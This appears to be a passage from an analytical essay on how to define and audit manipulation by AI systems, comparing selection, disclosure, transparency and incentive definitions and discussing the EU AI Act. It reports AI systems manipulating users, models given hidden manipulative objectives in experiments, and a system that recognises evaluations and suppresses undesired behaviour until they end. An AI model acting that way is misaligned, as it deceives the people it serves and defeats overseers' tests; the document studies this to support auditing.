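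### Four target-neutral definitions

A target-neutral definition mentions the influencer or the process but no flaw in the target. The main candidates count an AI system as manipulating a person when:

- Selection: it chooses what to show her for its effect on her behaviour and not for its relevance to her decision.
- Disclosure: she acts differently from how she would have acted if it had told her everything relevant that it knew.
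- Transparency: its influence on her would fail if she knew its method. This turns the transparency test into a full definition.
- Incentive: its training gives it more reward if her behaviour changes.

The table shows which of five hypothetical cases each definition counts as manipulation. In every case, the influencer is an AI system.

| Case | Selection | Disclosure | Transparency | Incentive |
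|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prosecutor openly designs an investigation to get convictions | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A firm shows a doctor one success out of five trials | Yes | Depends on the other results | Yes | Yes |
| A chair sets the order of votes | Only if it covers options as well as information | No | No | Yes |
| A doctor says that 10 per cent die, not that 90 per cent survive | Yes | Depends on what counts as disclosure | Depends on the patient | Yes |
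| A teacher simplifies | No | Sometimes | No | Yes |

The incentive definition is much too broad, because it counts teaching as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that chooses the order of maths exercises to help students learn, which would be useless without an incentive to change what students believe. The definition is also too narrow, since a language model may copy emotional blackmail from the novels in its training data even if no reward depended on how readers respond.

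The disclosure definition is more plausible but gives odd results. The prosecutor never learns who is guilty, so he has nothing to disclose and doesn't manipulate the judge. The other prosecutor, who knows and draws lots, would manipulate her whenever he accused an innocent person, even though his reports are just as reliable.

The results for the leaflet are just as uneven. The doctor prescribes the drug after reading about one success, but if she had seen all five results, she would have prescribed it only if at least three were successes. Of the 915 leaflets, 500 come from firms with three or more successes and 415 from firms with one or two. An AI system that wrote them all by the same rule would manipulate her with 415 of them and not with the other 500.

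Ordinary bargaining also counts as manipulation under the disclosure definition. If a buyer pays $100 for a bicycle that a sales system would have sold for $80, she would have acted differently had she known. Simplified teaching may count too. If a teacher tells a pupil that planets move in ellipses but doesn't explain how they also pull on one another, the fuller explanation might have helped him predict Mercury's position, or it might have left him too confused to answer. Full disclosure therefore isn't always a good standard for people who can't absorb everything.

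Framing poses another problem for this definition. The two wordings state the same fact, so the doctor has withheld nothing about survival. The definition covers the case only if full disclosure includes both wordings. But hearing the second wording would change a person's decision only if they are swayed by wording, which is the flaw that a target-neutral definition was supposed to leave out.

The transparency definition correctly counts the leaflet as manipulation. The doctor prescribed the drug only because she thought the firm might have chosen its trial at random. If she had known that the firm reports a success whenever it has one, she would have prescribed something else. But the definition is too broad, because it also covers honest mistakes. If a chatbot accidentally invents a court case, a lawyer may rely on the citation only because he doesn't know how the chatbot produced it.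 The chatbot has misled him, but it does not seem to have manipulated him. The Commission likewise thinks that Article 5(1)(a) may not cover incidental falsehoods of this kind if the provider has warned users and taken suitable precautions.

Transparency can also be too narrow a definition, because it gives the least protection to people with strong biases, who need it most. If a patient understands framing and the figure of 10 per cent still frightens her into refusing, the definition doesn't count the doctor's influence as manipulation, because it works even though she knows about it. A patient who could have overcome the bias would count as manipulated.

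### Testing selection by changing the facts

The selection definition best fits most people's judgements about these cases, though it needs a small extension to cover the chair, who controls options rather than information. It is hard to tell whether a system chose something for its effect or for its relevance, since good advice usually has both. For example, a doctor may mention a drug's most important benefit because it will get the patient to take it.

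One solution is to ask whether the system would still push in the same direction if the facts were different. A teacher would have taught that orbits are circular if the evidence had favoured that. But a firm reports a success whether it has one or five, and a prosecutor seeks convictions whether or not the defendants are guilty. A doctor who wants to discourage treatment would mention the death rate whether it was 10 per cent or 2.

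An auditor could apply this to a shopping assistant without a theory of how shoppers reason. The auditor would invent 1,000 shoppers, half of whom would be better off with product A and half with product B. If the assistant chooses by relevance, it should recommend A to about 500 of them. Suppose it recommends A to 800, including 300 who would be better off with B. It might be favouring A's seller, or it might just have too little information about B. The auditor can then change the assistant's instructions so that its operator earns the same from both products. If recommendations of A fall to about 500, the difference in earnings was probably the cause, and if they stay at 800, a lack of information is more likely.

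Yue and colleagues changed models' goals in a similar way. When they instructed DeepSeek-V3.2 to pursue aims such as steering users towards an option or making them more dependent, its score for fostering dependency rose by 0.70 points. When they told it to be objective and respect users' autonomy, the score fell by 1.41. The same changes barely changed how well simulated users resisted GPT-5.4.

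Defining manipulation as choosing words for their effect rather than their relevance is too broad. The definition would cover defence lawyers, campaigners and advertisers, who argue for one side whatever the facts are, though most of them do so openly. It would also cover a chatbot that begins with a friendly greeting so that people will reply, which hardly seems worth banning. A practical definition would therefore need a further condition, such as concealment or significant harm.

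### What the other definitions ask of an auditor

To apply the disclosure definition, an auditor would have to find out what information the system had. That is feasible for a firm's trial results or the documents a chatbot retrieved, but much harder for what a language model learned in training. The auditor would also need to show the missing information to a comparable group of people and see whether they acted differently.

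Testing the transparency definition requires a similar experiment, in which one group learns the method of influence. Smith and colleagues ran one with 488 people who sought advice from a language model that was pursuing a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that pointed out the model's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. Their beliefs moved towards the model's objective 78 per cent less than those of people without the interface.

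Most of this influence failed once people knew about it, but this doesn't show that it relied on a flaw, because an ideal agent would also trust advice less after learning that the adviser had a hidden aim. The experiment also couldn't always be repeated with a commercial system. Smith and colleagues set the hidden objective themselves, but Carroll and colleagues point out that even designers don't fully understand how some of their systems behave, and nobody can tell users about a method that hasn't been identified.

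Identifying a system's incentives requires access to its training set-up but not to its users. Carroll and colleagues suggest drawing a causal influence diagram, which shows the system's decisions, the parts of the world they affect and the reward it receives. The system has an incentive to control a person's behaviour if a path runs from its decisions through that behaviour to its reward. For example, if a video service rewards its recommender for total viewing over a month, today's recommendations can change a viewer's tastes, and her new tastes can increase next week's viewing. If the reward depends only on whether she watches the next video, no path runs through next week's tastes to the reward.

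An auditor who finds an incentive to manipulate has a warning before anyone is harmed, though not evidence that anyone has been manipulated. The main obstacle to finding one is that companies rarely let outsiders examine such systems. Tests that only observe behaviour can fail if a system learns to recognise an evaluation and stops its undesired behaviour until the evaluation is over, which is one of the Commission's examples of deception.

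### Systems that may have no intentions

In most accounts of manipulation between people, the manipulator must intend to influence the target. Carroll and colleagues explain why it is risky to drop this condition for AI. During training, a system may try actions at random, and one might happen to be covert, harmful and well rewarded. It seems wrong to call this manipulation if the system doesn't do it consistently.

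They therefore look for definitions of intent that don't depend on whether a system has a mind. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, roughly, a system intended an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and expected no alternative to do better. A system that reports the firm's one success meets this definition if it could have reported a failure and expected a lower score for doing so. But to check what the system expected, an auditor must find its model of the world and its utility function, which are hard to identify inside a language model.

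An alternative, based on work by Kenton and colleagues, is to test how a system adapts when people's responses change. Suppose the firm's system learned to report successes because doctors then prescribed the drug. If doctors began to prescribe it more after frank reports of failure, and the system switched to those, that would suggest it had been choosing its reports for their effect.

Yue and colleagues use a more direct method. They have each model write down its reasoning before it replies, and a second model checks the reasoning and the reply for planned manipulation. This can distinguish a planned omission from an accidental one, but only if the written reasoning reflects what produced the reply. The prompt also gives the first model a hidden goal and asks how it will achieve that goal, so some of the planning the second model finds is there because the researchers asked for it.

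The law can avoid relying on machine intentions by assigning responsibility to people. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that one could impute an AI system's intention from the intentions of its designers, the purpose of the product, the intentions of the user, or the foreseeable effect, as in negligence. These sources can imply different intentions. The designers of a companion app may want to comfort lonely people, while the app's subscription model depends on keeping them talking, and some users will foreseeably stop seeing their friends.

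The Commission relies largely on effects and precautions. The phrase "purposefully manipulative" in Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act seems to require intent, but the Commission applies it to techniques that "objectively aim" to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. A system can use such techniques even if no human intended it to, perhaps because it learned them from its training data or because people rated answers that used them highly. The ban doesn't apply if the manipulation is incidental and the provider took appropriate precautions against significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* likewise concludes that the ban doesn't depend on an intention to manipulate.

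The selection definition can avoid the problem in a similar way. An auditor can test whether a system selected its output "for its effect" by changing the facts and the system's goals and observing how the output changes. She can do this whether or not the system has anything we should call an intention, even though the phrase sounds like it describes a motive.

### Why keep flaws in the definition?

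Definitions of manipulation that focus on hidden information can miss influence that openly exploits real people's biases. The Commission imagines a toy that gives a child digital rewards and praise for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture. The toy need not hide anything from the child to exploit her, because she is too young to weigh an immediate reward against a later injury. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that draws users into a long series of videos, which they keep watching because they have already spent so much time on the series. An ideally rational agent would ignore that time because it can't be recovered.

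Requiring manipulation to exploit a flaw also limits how much influence counts as manipulation. Under this requirement, a lawyer who presents only her client's side to a competent judge would not be manipulating the judge, and an advertisement that openly lists a product's real advantages would usually not be manipulative either. The Commission similarly does not regard advertising as manipulative in itself.

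But limiting the definition to cases that involve flaws also excludes the drug firm and the chatbot with a hidden commission, which mislead people who reason well. A requirement of significant harm, like the one in Article 5, excludes trivial cases but not these. The reference to flaws is therefore easier to replace when it serves to limit the definition than when it serves to protect people who have those flaws.

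That suggests treating the exploitation of a flaw as only one way of manipulating someone. An AI system could count as manipulating a person if it exploits a flaw in her reasoning, or if it selects what she sees for its effect on her behaviour without letting her know. With a threshold for harm, this definition would cover the drug leaflet, the framed statistic, the toy and the hidden commission, and leave out the teacher and most advertisers. It would also leave out the prosecutor and the chair, who steer people openly. Anyone who thinks these two are manipulators would have to drop the secrecy condition, and would then need another way to exclude defence lawyers.
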